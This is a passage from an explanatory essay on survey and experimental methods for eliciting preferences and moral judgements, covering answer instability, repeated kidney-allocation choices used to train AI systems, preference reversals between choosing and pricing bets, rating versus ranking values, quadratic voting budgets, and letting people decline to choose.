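The shopkeeper fits this account well. Suppose he has ten relevant thoughts about the two projects, and seven favour the wetland. If he answers from the first thought that comes to mind, he ticks A 70% of the time. If he considers three different thoughts and goes with the majority, he ticks A about 82% of the time. Thinking harder makes him more consistent, although his underlying views haven't changed. If his thoughts were evenly balanced, he would tick each option half the time, even though he had plenty to say about both projects.

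Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey that asked people what went through their minds as they answered. Many mentioned considerations on both sides, and these people were more likely to give a different answer at a second interview. In Zaller and Feldman's view, an unstable answer is still informative because it is a small sample of what the person thinks. Unlike Achen, they hold that the person may have no single true opinion.

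Converse had considered the possibility that his coin-tossers were torn, but thought it absurd because the wording of the private-business question would have had to leave one group perfectly balanced between the two sides and another completely certain, with hardly anyone in between. As the two towns show, though, he could not establish from three interviews that hardly anyone was in between.

He did suggest a useful way to tell torn people from those without a view: make one side of the question slightly easier to agree with. This should sway torn people towards that side, while people with no view should go on answering at random. Adding a bench to the wetland plan, for example, would sway the teacher but not the violinist, so someone who isn't swayed may still have thought about the question.

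In 2019, Freeder, Lenz and Turney re-examined whose opinions are stable, using American and British surveys that interviewed the same people more than once. They found that people held stable policy opinions mainly when they knew which positions go together politically and agreed with their own party on the issue. This makes Achen's explanation less convincing as a general account, because if vague questions were the main cause of instability, knowing where the parties stand should not make so much difference.

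It also raises doubt about the stable answers. Someone who knows where her party stands can give the same answer every time by remembering the party's position. She may have adopted that position as her own, or chosen the party because of it, or she may just be reporting what people on her side say. Repeating the question can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Who should get the kidney?

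The political surveys covered subjects that many people had never thought about, and each question was repeated only a few times. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same question up to twenty times. Each question described two fictional patients who needed a kidney, and participants chose which of them should get the only one available. AI researchers use questions like these to teach systems how people would want scarce medical resources allocated, and they nearly always ask each person a given question only once.

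Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten online sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, three meant to be easy and three meant to be controversial. In the first study, the patients differed in how much life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they drank and how many serious crimes they had committed. The second study used years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, hours of work after the transplant and obesity. It also showed each repeated pair twice per session. The patients swapped sides and their characteristics changed order between presentations, so that participants would be less likely to recognise a pair or repeat an answer just by clicking on the same side.

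The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but many dropped out. The results come from the 19 and 52 who answered at least half of the questions. These participants are probably more conscientious than most survey respondents, especially since the researchers also excluded any session in which someone failed an attention check.

For each pair, the researchers measured stability as the percentage of times a participant chose the patient they picked more often. Someone who picked the same patient eight times out of ten scored 80%. Average stability on the easy pairs was about 99% or higher in both studies. On the controversial pairs, it was 90% to 95% in the first study, where only one of the three pairs divided people much, and 86% to 88% in the second. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study answered consistently on all six pairs.

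These scores make respondents look more consistent than they are. The lowest possible score is 50%, but someone who chose by tossing a coin would average about 62% over ten presentations and 59% over twenty, because she would rarely split her choices exactly evenly and whichever patient she picked more often would count as her usual choice. Two answers from the same person also match less often than her score suggests. If she picks one patient with a probability of 86%, two of her answers will match about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

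With this many repetitions, we can check which of the two imaginary towns the participants resemble. If they had been a mixture of people with fixed views and coin-tossers, an average of about 87% would mean that about two-thirds never changed their answer and nearly everyone else scored around 60%. If everyone had leaned equally strongly, between 6% and 24% would never have changed, depending on how many sessions they completed. In the second study, between about a quarter and two-fifths of participants never changed their answer on a given controversial pair, roughly half scored between 70% and 99%, and about 15% scored lower than that. (These shares are approximate because the published counts add up to 55 people instead of 52.) Neither model fits. Most people had a leaning, the leanings varied a lot in strength, and only a minority answered as if at random.

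On one of the controversial pairs, participants' choices split 53% to 47%. A single survey could not have shown whether they held opposing views or were answering at random. Because the same people answered the question repeatedly, we know that the split was mostly due to disagreement between people, and only partly to people changing their own answers.

### Why the answers changed

Carelessness does not seem to explain much of the instability in the kidney studies. In the second study, a message asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On controversial pairs, they took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, with a median of eight seconds instead of six. Nor was there simply too much information to take in. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed in all five characteristics, as they did in the controversial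 pairs, and participants' answers were still 99% stable.

The best predictor of consistency was how close the choice seemed to be. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each characteristic, then used those weights to score both patients in each repeated pair. On the controversial pairs, people were more consistent when the two patients' scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. The method may have produced some of this correlation, because the weights were estimated partly from answers to the repeated pairs. If someone kept switching on a pair, the model would tend to give those two patients similar scores. But the repeated pairs were only a fifth of the questions, and close calls should be harder to answer consistently anyway.

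Some people who switched may have thought the two patients equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that such a person can choose differently on different days without changing how she decides. She might have chosen to toss a coin if the survey had let her. The researchers add that the choice still matters very much to the patients, even if she considers them equally deserving. Switching is also a problem for anyone who trains an AI system on the answers, because close calls are the ones that show where a person's preference shifts from one patient to the other, and they are the least stable.

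The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from models of the same person on different days matched about 80% of the time. Predictions from models of different people matched about 74% of the time, so people appeared to agree with their own past selves only slightly more than with strangers. This comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they were, because the models of different people used all of each person's answers, while the models of the same person used one session each and were less accurate. When the researchers simulated someone who followed a fixed rule perfectly, predictions from different sessions still matched only about 88% of the time. The gap between 80% and 88% is therefore a better guide to how much people changed the way they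 decided.

### Sacrificing one to save five

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested whether people change their moral judgements because they have found a reason to. They used six dilemmas in which a character can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants used a seven-point scale, with "neither" in the middle, to rate whether the character should do this. They rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. The researchers changed the characters' names so that participants would be less likely to remember the stories.

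Among the 288 people who completed both rounds, about half of all ratings changed, and 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other. That share ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Ratings that switched sides moved by three and a half points on average, so these were not just small shifts around the middle. The overall correlation between rounds was 0.66, similar to that of widely used questionnaires about general moral principles, so the dilemmas do not seem unusually confusing.

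The reversals were spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a few careless ones. If every rating had the same 14% chance of reversing, about 40% of participants would have had no reversals, 40% would have had one and 16% two. The actual figures were 46%, 33% and 16%. About half of the participants reversed on one or two dilemmas and were steady on the rest, much as Converse supposed that people have views on some issues and not on others.

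A third round, with 241 of the same people, let the researchers look for real changes of mind. Someone who changes a rating for a good reason should keep the new one. But people who had reversed a rating between the first two rounds had nearly five times the odds of reversing between the second and third. Some people reported changing their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas, but they accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to change.

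People don't always know why they changed their minds, so the self-reports may miss some cases. The repeated reversals are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that most people who switched were unsure rather than persuaded.

### What a changed answer leaves open

People can change their minds within a single interview. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation and asked them to explain their choices. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, apparently because explaining themselves made them think about what mattered. In a survey, their early and late answers would have conflicted, and a researcher might have dismissed both as noise, even though the later answers may have been the best available evidence of what they valued.

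Repeating questions both within a session and between sessions can help distinguish real changes from noise. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a kidney study from 2025, used the same six scenarios twice in every session. If people contradict themselves as often within a session as between sessions, the changes between sessions are probably noise too. If their answers agree within each session but differ between sessions, something about them or their circumstances has changed. It could be a considered change of mind or their mood that day, and it takes a third or fourth session to see whether the new answer lasts.

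An unstable answer is a reason to ask more questions before deciding that a respondent has no view. She may have changed her mind, misread the question, been torn, or thought the options equally good. If her answers over many repetitions are indistinguishable from coin tosses, we can conclude that she has no settled preference between those two options, though she may still have thought about them.

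### What a repeated answer leaves open

People can also give the same answer twice because they remember the first one. Two weeks is too short to forget most interviews, though two years is long enough. Someone who has seen the same pair of patients a dozen times may well recognise them even when they have swapped sides. In the study of sacrificial dilemmas, the correlation between rounds rose from 0.66 to 0.74 by the third round. Memory might explain the rise, or people might have been settling on a view because the researchers kept asking for one. Some of the rise might also be due to which participants dropped out.

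Researchers can reduce the effect of memory by waiting longer before they repeat the question and by changing details that shouldn't matter. Changing the order of the answers also reveals respondents who, like the commuter, always tick the first box.

Repeating a question in the same form can't distinguish a considered judgement from a shortcut that the respondent uses every time. A participant in the kidney study might look only at how many years of life each patient would gain, because that number is the easiest to compare. She would choose the same patient every time, whichever side the patient was on and however long the researchers waited. So would someone who had thought carefully about all five characteristics and concluded that only years of life should count. An annotator who sees the same two responses again a month later may also be consistent only because she uses a shortcut.

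## Ask in a different format

Respondents who rely on a shortcut may answer consistently in one format but differently in another. The kidney-study participant who picks whichever patient has more years to live can apply that rule whenever two patients appear side by side. If she had to score each patient separately out of 100, she might think about their children or their drinking, and give the higher score to a patient she had turned down. Someone convinced that only years of life should count would rank the patients the same way in both formats.

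This test relies on procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference order. Suppose a resident chooses the wetland over the concert hall, and the town then asks what sum of money she would find exactly as good as each project. If she thinks the wetland is better, she should also think the sum that matches it is better than the sum that matches the hall. More money is better than less, so she should name a larger sum for the wetland. If she names a larger sum for the hall, either her preferences are circular or the two questions elicited different preferences.

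### The safe bet and the long shot

The best-known violations involve gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Based on earlier work, they believed that people choose between bets mainly by the chances of winning but price them mainly by the amounts, so they predicted that many people would choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

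In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. 73% of the students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% never made it.

The students chose each kind of bet about half the time, so careless slips should have produced the two kinds of reversal about equally often. Instead, in 42.5% of the paired answers, students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, and in only 3.1% did they do the opposite. The students did not seem indifferent between the bets, because they rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, and just as high on the pairs where they reversed. In the kidney studies people mostly changed their answers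 on close calls, but these students reversed preferences that they described as fairly strong.

In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, people stated the highest price they would pay for each bet instead of the lowest they would accept. Reversals became less common, mainly because people no longer put such high prices on the long shots. People were more likely to choose the safe bet when the long shot could lose more, with a correlation of 0.82 across the pairs, but the possible losses did not affect their bids. The relative size of the prizes affected the bids but had almost no correlation with the choices.

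In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to rule out carelessness. They tested 14 students individually, let them play the bets on a roulette wheel for real money, asked for each choice and price three times, and reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Six students still priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safe one, and five more did so sometimes.

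The experimenter then tried to persuade 11 of the students to change their answers. If they refused, he showed them how their answers could cost them money. Suppose a student prefers the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $7. The experimenter can sell her the long shot for $7, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $4. She now has neither bet and is $3 poorer, and he can start again. Six students changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing about this trick. The other two changed nothing and insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

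The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that the finding did not matter for economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, and that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, whom participants might suspect of tricking them. They then designed experiments to rule out as many of these as they could. Reversals persisted even when participants' pay depended on their answers. Participants who received a fixed payment put a higher price on the long shot in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. When the payment depended on their answers, the figure was 70%.

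### Circular preferences or bad prices?

Reversals could still have come from the way researchers encouraged honest prices. The usual method, which Lichtenstein and Slovic used in their third experiment, is to draw a random offer and buy the bet if the offer is at least as high as the stated price. Under standard economic theory, people do best by naming what the bet is worth to them. But if they judge gambles in ways the theory rules out, they might have consistent preferences and still name a price that differs from the bet's value to them.

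In *The causes of preference reversal* (1990), the psychologists Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided this problem by using prices only to rank the bets. They told participants that they might get to play either the bet they had chosen from a pair or the one they had priced higher. This removed the random offer, but the reversals remained.

They also asked people to choose between each bet and a sum of cash, which can distinguish circular preferences from bad prices. Suppose a student prefers the safe bet, which she priced at $4, to the long shot, which she priced at $7. She is then offered $5 instead of each bet, and takes the $5 over the safe bet. If she prefers the long shot to the $5, her preferences are circular, because she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to the $5, and the $5 to the safe bet. If she also takes the $5 over the long shot, her choices are consistent,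 but she has overpriced the long shot, since she said it was worth $7 and gave it up for $5.

Only about a tenth of the reversals they examined in this way were circular. Nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone, and the rest involved underpricing the safe bet, with or without overpricing the long shot. So most people who reversed were consistent when they only had to choose, and their order changed when they had to name a price. This is better evidence of a failure of procedure invariance than a reversal alone.

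A likely reason is that people give more weight to information in the same units as their answer. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, calls this compatibility. Since prices and prizes are both in dollars, a $40 prize has a stronger effect on a price than on a choice. He reports a study of two bets, an 8/9 chance of winning $4 and a 1/9 chance of winning $40. Of the participants, 71% chose the safer bet but 67% put a higher price on the other one, so at least 38% must have done both.

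Compatibility also explains results outside gambling. Tversky describes a study in which people predicted companies' market values from their previous values in dollars and their rank by profits. People who predicted a dollar figure gave the previous dollar value twice as much relative weight as people who predicted a rank. Another study used pairs of payments, one smaller and sooner, the other larger and later. Overall, people chose the sooner payment 74% of the time but put a higher price on the later one 75% of the time.

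When the prizes were things like a week's pass to all the cinemas in town, reversals fell by nearly half. That supports compatibility but doesn't explain the remaining reversals. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared ratings of how attractive bets were with the prices people would pay for them. They proposed that a new format changes how people combine a bet's features, because their data did not fit the theory that it changes the weight of each feature. Economists have since shown that they can account for reversals by allowing for some randomness in people's choices and asking people to match bets by their chances of winning instead of by price. Some of the classic reversals may therefore be ordinary inconsistency around a steady preference, made worse by a format that inflates the price people put on long shots.

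### A price for lives on the road

The format also matters when people decide how much to spend on saving lives, which is more of a value judgement than a preference between two bets. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (2012, reprinted from 1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic presented people with two road-safety programmes for Israel, where about 600 people died in traffic accidents each year. Programme X would reduce deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million.

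When people had to choose between the two programmes, 67% favoured X, which cost $55 million. Another group saw the same figures without the cost of X, and had to fill in the cost that would make the programmes equally attractive, a task called matching. Anyone who fills in more than $55 million should choose X, and anyone who fills in less should choose Y. Only 4% of the matching group gave a figure that favoured X.

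Programme X saves 70 more lives than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 for each extra life. Someone who chooses X is willing to pay at least that much. A matching question instead asks what X would have to cost to be as good as Y. Someone who answers $40 million is willing to pay an extra $28 million for the 70 lives, or $400,000 each. Two-thirds of people chose X, implying that they valued an extra life at more than $614,000, but hardly anyone gave a matching answer that implied such a high value.

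Tversky and his co-authors proposed that when people choose between options, they give extra weight to the attribute they think is more important. Most people think lives matter more than money, which gives them an easy reason to pick X. To fill in a missing cost, they have to work out how much money would make up for how many deaths, so they can't answer just by saying that lives come first. The same effect would explain Slovic's earlier experiments, in which participants made two players equal in value and then usually chose the one with the higher batting average.

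Matching may not show what people really think either. If compatibility is right, people who have to answer in dollars will pay too much attention to dollars. Researchers could check this by giving some people both costs and asking them for the missing number of deaths. If these answers favour X much more often than the dollar answers do, the units of the answer explain part of the gap between matching and choice.

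The format affected which way people answered. Most of them surely cared about both lives and money, but they may not have had a fixed rate for trading one against the other. A ministry that asked only for choices would conclude that the public wanted the expensive programme, and adding a "no opinion" option would probably not show that this answer depended on the format.

### Rating values and ranking them

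Researchers who study general values have argued for decades about whether respondents should rate each value separately or rank them. In 1973 the psychologist Milton Rokeach published a survey that asked people to rank 18 goals, such as freedom, equality and a world at peace, by their importance as guiding principles in life, and then to rank 18 personal qualities, such as honesty and ambition. Ranking 18 items involves 153 forced comparisons, and few people can have thought about all of them before.

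The argument for ranking is that values compete. Nearly everyone will say that freedom, equality and peace are all very important, but those answers do not help predict whether they will support a policy that increases equality but reduces freedom. Ratings also make satisficing easy, because a respondent can give everything the top score.

Ranking loses other information. A person who cares deeply about all 18 goals and a person who hardly cares about any can produce identical lists. Someone who values freedom and equality the same still has to put one of them first. Ranking also makes values look more opposed than they are, because moving one value up must move another down. If people ranked four values at random, their ranks for any two of the values would have a correlation of −1/3. A researcher who did not allow for this might conclude from these random rankings that people who care about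 order tend not to care about free speech.

In 1985, Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick compared the two formats using an American survey in which some respondents ranked 13 qualities parents might want in a child, including obedience and good judgement, and others rated them. The public's overall order of preference was similar in both formats. But the rankings suggested that parents who valued independent thinking placed less value on obedience, while the ratings did not show the same opposition, so it seems many parents wanted both. A researcher could have used either format to find out which qualities Americans value most, but the choice of format could change the answer to whether two values conflict in people's minds.

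In a later paper, Krosnick and Alwin found that much of the difference between ratings and rankings came from people who rated everything nearly the same. Without them, the ratings looked more like the rankings. Some of these people probably gave an easy answer to save effort. Others may have meant it, since a person can value honesty, consideration and curiosity in a child about equally. Excluding these respondents improves the data only if they had priorities they did not bother to report.

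### Four goals for a country

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart built a theory of social change on a much shorter forced choice. He argued that people who grow up in prosperity take economic and physical security for granted and give priority to freedom and self-expression. To test this, researchers have asked survey respondents in many countries to choose the most important and second most important of four goals: maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices, and protecting freedom of speech. Inglehart classed those who picked order and prices as "materialists", those who picked a say in government and free speech as "postmaterialists", and everyone else as mixed.

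One of the six possible pairs of goals makes a person a postmaterialist and another makes them a materialist, so if people without a view ticked at random, a sixth of them would count as each. The bigger problem is that only one of the four goals, fighting rising prices, is about the economy. Suppose prices are steady but jobs are scarce, and a worker who fears losing her job is asked for her two priorities. She has no reason to pick fighting rising prices, and without it she can't be classed as a materialist, however worried she is about money. If she then picks two of the other three goals at random, she has a one in three chance of being classed as a postmaterialist.

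Harold Clarke and colleagues tested this in survey experiments in Canada and Germany, published in 1999. For some respondents, they replaced the goal of fighting rising prices with one about unemployment. With that single change, many more people were classified as materialists and fewer as postmaterialists. Clarke and colleagues argued that some of the apparent rise of postmaterialism in earlier decades was an effect of the list, because inflation had fallen and unemployment had become the greater worry.

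Inglehart and Paul Abramson replied that younger generations had remained more postmaterialist than older ones through years of both high and low inflation, which a badly chosen item would not explain. This is a reasonable defence of the differences between generations, but a much weaker defence of the label given to any one person or the share of a country's people counted as postmaterialist in a particular year. Clarke's respondents may well have had real and steady priorities, but some could not report their main one because it was not on the list.

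### Giving people a budget of votes

Even if a short list misclassifies people, making them weigh one issue against another may still reveal something that separate ratings do not. Cavaillé and colleagues point out that people who never have to give anything up may answer partly to show which side they are on. A Democrat who cares little about gun control may say she strongly supports it because Democrats do. Cavaillé and colleagues add that a more demanding format might not be worth the effort if everyone answered sincerely.

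Cavaillé and colleagues randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to one of three formats for the same ten policies. One group used a Likert scale to say whether they favoured or opposed each policy and how strongly. A second group used the same scale and also rated how important each issue was to them personally. The third group had 100 credits to use on votes for or against the policies. The credits needed for each policy were the square of the number of votes, so one vote took one credit, two took four and three took nine.

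A respondent might cast seven votes for gun control (49 credits), five against an abortion ban (25), four for a higher minimum wage (16), three against a border wall (9) and one for parental leave (1), which uses up the budget. An eighth vote for gun control would take another 15 credits, so she would have to cut votes elsewhere, for example by dropping three of her four votes for a higher minimum wage. Each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last, which discourages people from putting everything into one issue, and the fixed budget prevents them from voting strongly on every issue.

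The researchers then gave respondents ways to act on their views. Respondents could donate part of a $100 lottery prize, if they won it, to a group on either side of the gun control or immigration debate. Four months later, some could also write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. In each question format, people who reported stronger opinions generally did more to act on them, so even the simple Likert scale gave some information about how strongly people felt.

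The votes usually predicted behavior better. On gun control, the researchers compared the average donations of people at the two ends of each scale, counting gifts to groups that opposed gun control as negative. The gap was about $20 wider with votes than with the Likert scale, and about $7 wider when the importance question was added to the scale. Votes also better predicted immigration donations and letters about abortion. For letters about the minimum wage, votes had almost no advantage in one of the analyses.

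These gaps may exaggerate how much better the votes predicted behaviour. If one format spreads people half as widely along its scale as another, the gap in donations between the two ends of its scale will be twice as large, even when both formats correlate equally with donations. The votes did leave fewer people at the extremes, and Cavaillé and colleagues say that the noise grew along with the signal. Their results on equal pay are more convincing. Nearly everyone strongly supported it on the Likert scale, but among people given a budget, the share who were women rose steadily with the number of votes for it. The budget separated people who looked identical on the Likert scale, in a way that fits who stands to gain from the policy.

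The format has drawbacks. It needed a 90-second explanatory video, and 6% of people dropped out, compared with 1% in the other groups. If the budget is too tight, people may cut votes at random to stay within it. The number of votes a policy gets also depends on which other policies are on the list, much as the choices in Inglehart's question depend on its four goals.

Cavaillé and colleagues call this a forced-choice method because it forces respondents to make trade-offs. Respondents can still cast no votes on an issue and leave credits unspent, so someone with no view on the minimum wage does not have to take a side on it. The results are therefore good evidence for making people weigh issues against each other, but not for removing the option to give no opinion.

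The results also cannot show that people held these priorities before the survey. The researchers suggest that having to compare issues may help people realise what they care about most, so the survey may have helped to form the priorities it recorded. The opportunities to act do not settle this, because they came after the questions. Even the people who wrote letters four months later had just answered the ten questions again.

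### Were the preferences there all along?

Tversky concluded from the work on reversals that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, and construct different ones when asked in different ways. Unlike random error, this explains why researchers could predict the direction of the reversals before they ran the experiments.

Charles Plott, who had failed to get rid of the reversals in 1979, proposed in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but must discover them. In an unfamiliar task, they act on impulse or misunderstand what they are doing. With practice, feedback and a good reason to care about the outcome, they learn what they want and their choices become stable. On this view, a reversal on the first attempt reflects inexperience, and researchers should look at what people do after many attempts.

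The discovered preference hypothesis would explain why reversals between bets faded in experimental markets, where people repeated the task and lost money when they were inconsistent. It is also consistent with the students changing their answers once someone pointed out the problem. It less easily explains why higher stakes did not reduce reversals in Grether and Plott's own experiments, though Plott could reply that money is not enough without feedback.

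People may become consistent with practice without having found a preference they had all along. A student who keeps losing $3 will soon bring her prices into line with her choices, whatever she thinks of the bets. In a 2003 study of repeated auctions, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people's bids tended to move towards the market price they had just seen. Other people's prices should not have this effect if people are only discovering their own preferences, so some of what looks like discovery may be learning what others pay.

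Practice of this kind is also hard to arrange for most value judgements. People can't buy road safety repeatedly and learn each time whether the lives saved were worth the money. Plott's theory gives researchers good reason to distrust a single answer about the two programmes, but little idea of what to use instead.

Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, argued in 2008 that researchers had overstated how much people construct their preferences. He thinks people also have inherent preferences, which are fairly stable and may lie dormant until a person encounters something she is disposed to like. Someone may be disposed to like a medium-firm pillow without ever having thought about pillows. If she chose one from a catalogue, the descriptions or the other pillows on the page might sway her, but she would still sleep better on the medium-firm one.

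Simonson's argument is a reminder that experimenters deliberately look for cases where the format will matter. Lichtenstein and Slovic gave the two bets in each pair nearly the same average payoff. If they had offered a 99% chance of winning $4 against a 33% chance of winning $4, presumably nobody would have reversed their preference. In the kidney studies, people hardly ever changed their answers on the easy pairs. Stable dispositions would also help explain why Americans put the qualities of children in much the same order whether they ranked or rated them. But they would not explain why people price long shots so highly, or value lives more when choosing than when matching, so Simonson's account needs something like Tversky's alongside it.

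An inherent preference is not yet a value judgement. The pillow buyer has no opinion about firmness until she tries a pillow, so a survey that asked her beforehand would record a guess about what she will like. She can check that guess by trying one, but someone who decides which of two patients should get a kidney will never have an experience that settles the question in the same way. It is therefore much less clear what a dormant preference between the patients would be, or how a researcher could tell that a participant had one.

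## Let people decline to choose

Offering "no opinion" in a survey lets people who have no preference say so, and it usually leaves the balance between the two sides about the same. With shoppers, however, Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003) that letting people buy nothing changes how the remaining buyers divide between the products.

Suppose 100 shoppers must each pick one of three cameras, and 30 pick the cheap one, 45 the mid-priced one and 25 the expensive one. If they could also leave without a camera, and 20% of each group did, the shop would sell 24, 36 and 20, and each camera's share of sales would stay the same. Dhar and Simonson found that compromise options lose more buyers than this. A shopper who can't decide between saving money and getting a good camera may take the middle one because it avoids the worst of both, but if she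 can leave without buying, she doesn't have to choose. The shop might then sell 28, 30 and 22, and the mid-priced camera's share would fall from 45% to 37.5%.

Dhar (1997) had already argued that people often work out a preference only because they have to choose, and that they are more likely to put off choosing when the options are about equally attractive. *Rejectable Choice Sets* adds the complication that being able to decline may change people's choices even if nobody declines. Someone who must choose only has to decide which option is better, while someone who can refuse may also ask whether either is good enough. The two groups may therefore differ partly because they approached the question differently.

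### Sweetening one option

The small-improvement test is to make one option slightly better, for example by adding a bench to the wetland plan. The teacher, who is indifferent between the projects, should then choose the wetland, but the violinist, who can't rank them, should still decline. Before using the test on a resident who has declined to choose, the town must check that she thinks the bench is an improvement. If she does but still declines when the plan includes it, she probably wasn't indifferent.

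She might also decline because people can't always detect small differences in value. A bench that is plainly an improvement when she compares two wetland plans may be too small to notice when she compares a wetland with a concert hall. Adding more improvements helps test this explanation. If she still can't choose after the town has also added a boardwalk and a bird hide, it becomes harder to believe that she thought the projects equal and overlooked the difference.

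Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, describe how economists model someone like the violinist. She has several ways of evaluating the options and can't settle on one, so she prefers an option only if it does better on all of them. For gambles, the model is:

p ≽ q if and only if E_π[u(p)] ≥ E_π[u(q)] for every u in U and every π in Π

Here p ≽ q means that she thinks p is at least as good as q. Π is the set of probabilities she considers reasonable, U is the set of ways she might value money, and E_π[u(p)] is the average value of gamble p for one π from Π and one u from U. If both sets have only one member, she can rank any two gambles.

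Two of the gambles in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment depend on whether a dictionary's word of the day will be a verb. The steady gamble pays $9 if it isn't a verb and $11 if it is, and the lopsided gamble pays $14 if it isn't and $2 if it is. Someone who cares only about the average payout, and puts the chance of a verb at 5 in 14 (about 36%), should find the gambles equally good. Adding a cent to either would make her prefer it.

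Now suppose she thinks the chance is somewhere between 30% and 45% but can't be more precise. At 30%, the lopsided gamble is worth $10.40 and the steady one $9.60. At 45%, they are worth $8.60 and $9.90. Adding 50 cents to both payouts of the lopsided gamble still leaves it worth more than the steady one at 30% and less at 45%, so she still can't rank them. The lopsided gamble would need an extra $1.30 to be worth at least as much as the steady one across the whole range.

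The violinist's difficulty is about values rather than probabilities, but the same model applies. She might be unsure how much weight to give wildlife compared with music. If the wetland is far better under some of the weights she considers reasonable and far worse under others, a bench will not help her choose.

### Paying to put off a choice

If declining is free, people may do it to save effort. Some economists have therefore made people pay to decline. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure amount of cash. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) let participants either commit to the lottery or the cash and get slightly larger prizes, or keep both options open for a week and give up the extra money.

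This is close to a small-improvement test. Someone who thinks the lottery and the cash equally good loses nothing by committing, so she should take the extra money. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". But a person may also wait because she expects to know more about her finances in a week, or because she likes to keep her options open. Being willing to pay for a delay is therefore better evidence that she isn't indifferent than that she can't rank the options.

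In an experiment published in 2019, Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl let people have a randomising device choose for them. Participants faced a series of choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, both with the same two possible payouts. If a person can always rank the two, she should switch from the bet to the lottery at some point as the lottery's odds improve. She might be indifferent at that point and randomise there, but she has no reason to randomise repeatedly. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that half of the participants randomised more than once.

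People might also randomise because they like to spread their risk. In a follow-up experiment, Cettolin and Riedl charged participants a small fee to randomise. Among those who had randomised more than once, about a third were always willing to pay, which suggests that they valued randomising for its own sake. Half were never willing to pay, which fits people who can't rank the options and randomise only because they can do so for free. If half of the participants in the follow-up also randomised repeatedly, about a quarter of all participants in it randomised repeatedly but were never willing to pay.

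### Choosing headphones

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether people are more consistent when they are not forced to choose. They showed students in St Andrews all 26 possible selections of two or more headsets from a set of five. One group had to pick a headset each time. The other group could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one selection at random for each participant, who then made a final choice from it. A quarter of participants won the headset they had finally chosen. Winners paid £1 or 50p if they had earlier put off choosing from that selection, and £4 or £6 if they had earlier picked a different headset from it.

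About 35% of the people who could put off choosing did so at least once. Those people put off nearly half of their selections, or about one in six of the whole group's. In the first of the two experiments, participants had a reason to wait, because they knew they could try the headsets on before making their final choice. In the second, they would learn nothing new by waiting but put off choosing about as often, so curiosity about the headsets doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

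The researchers then checked whether people contradicted themselves, for example by picking headset A from one selection and headset B from another when both selections included both headsets. Of those who had to choose, 57% never contradicted themselves, compared with 71% of those who could put off choosing.

Some of this difference is automatic, because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by simulating people who chose at random from the same selections and subtracting the share who were consistent by chance. The corrected figures were 57% and 61%, so most of the gap disappeared.

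A personality questionnaire provides better evidence. The researchers compared the third of participants who described themselves as most indecisive with the third who described themselves as least indecisive:

| | Least indecisive: never contradicted themselves | Most indecisive: never contradicted themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 70% | 47% |
| Could put off choosing | 72% | 78% |

Decisive people were about equally consistent whether or not they had to choose, but indecisive people were much less consistent when they had to. One would expect this if some of the indecisive people's forced answers did not reflect a preference. But these figures are not corrected for the number of choices, and indecisive people probably put off more of them.

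The experiment has other weak points. In the first version, participants also saw each headset alone, and the researchers excluded 58 people who put off "choosing" even when there was only one headset, leaving only 86 in the group. The main results were similar with them included. A separate experiment with lotteries found no overall difference in consistency between the two formats.

### "The same" and "I don't know"

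Putting off a choice is an indirect way to say that one has no preference. Nielsen and Rigotti let people say so directly, and separated ties from failures to rank. Their 639 online participants could rank one of two gambles higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". They answered 50 questions in this format and the same 50 without the "I don't know" option.

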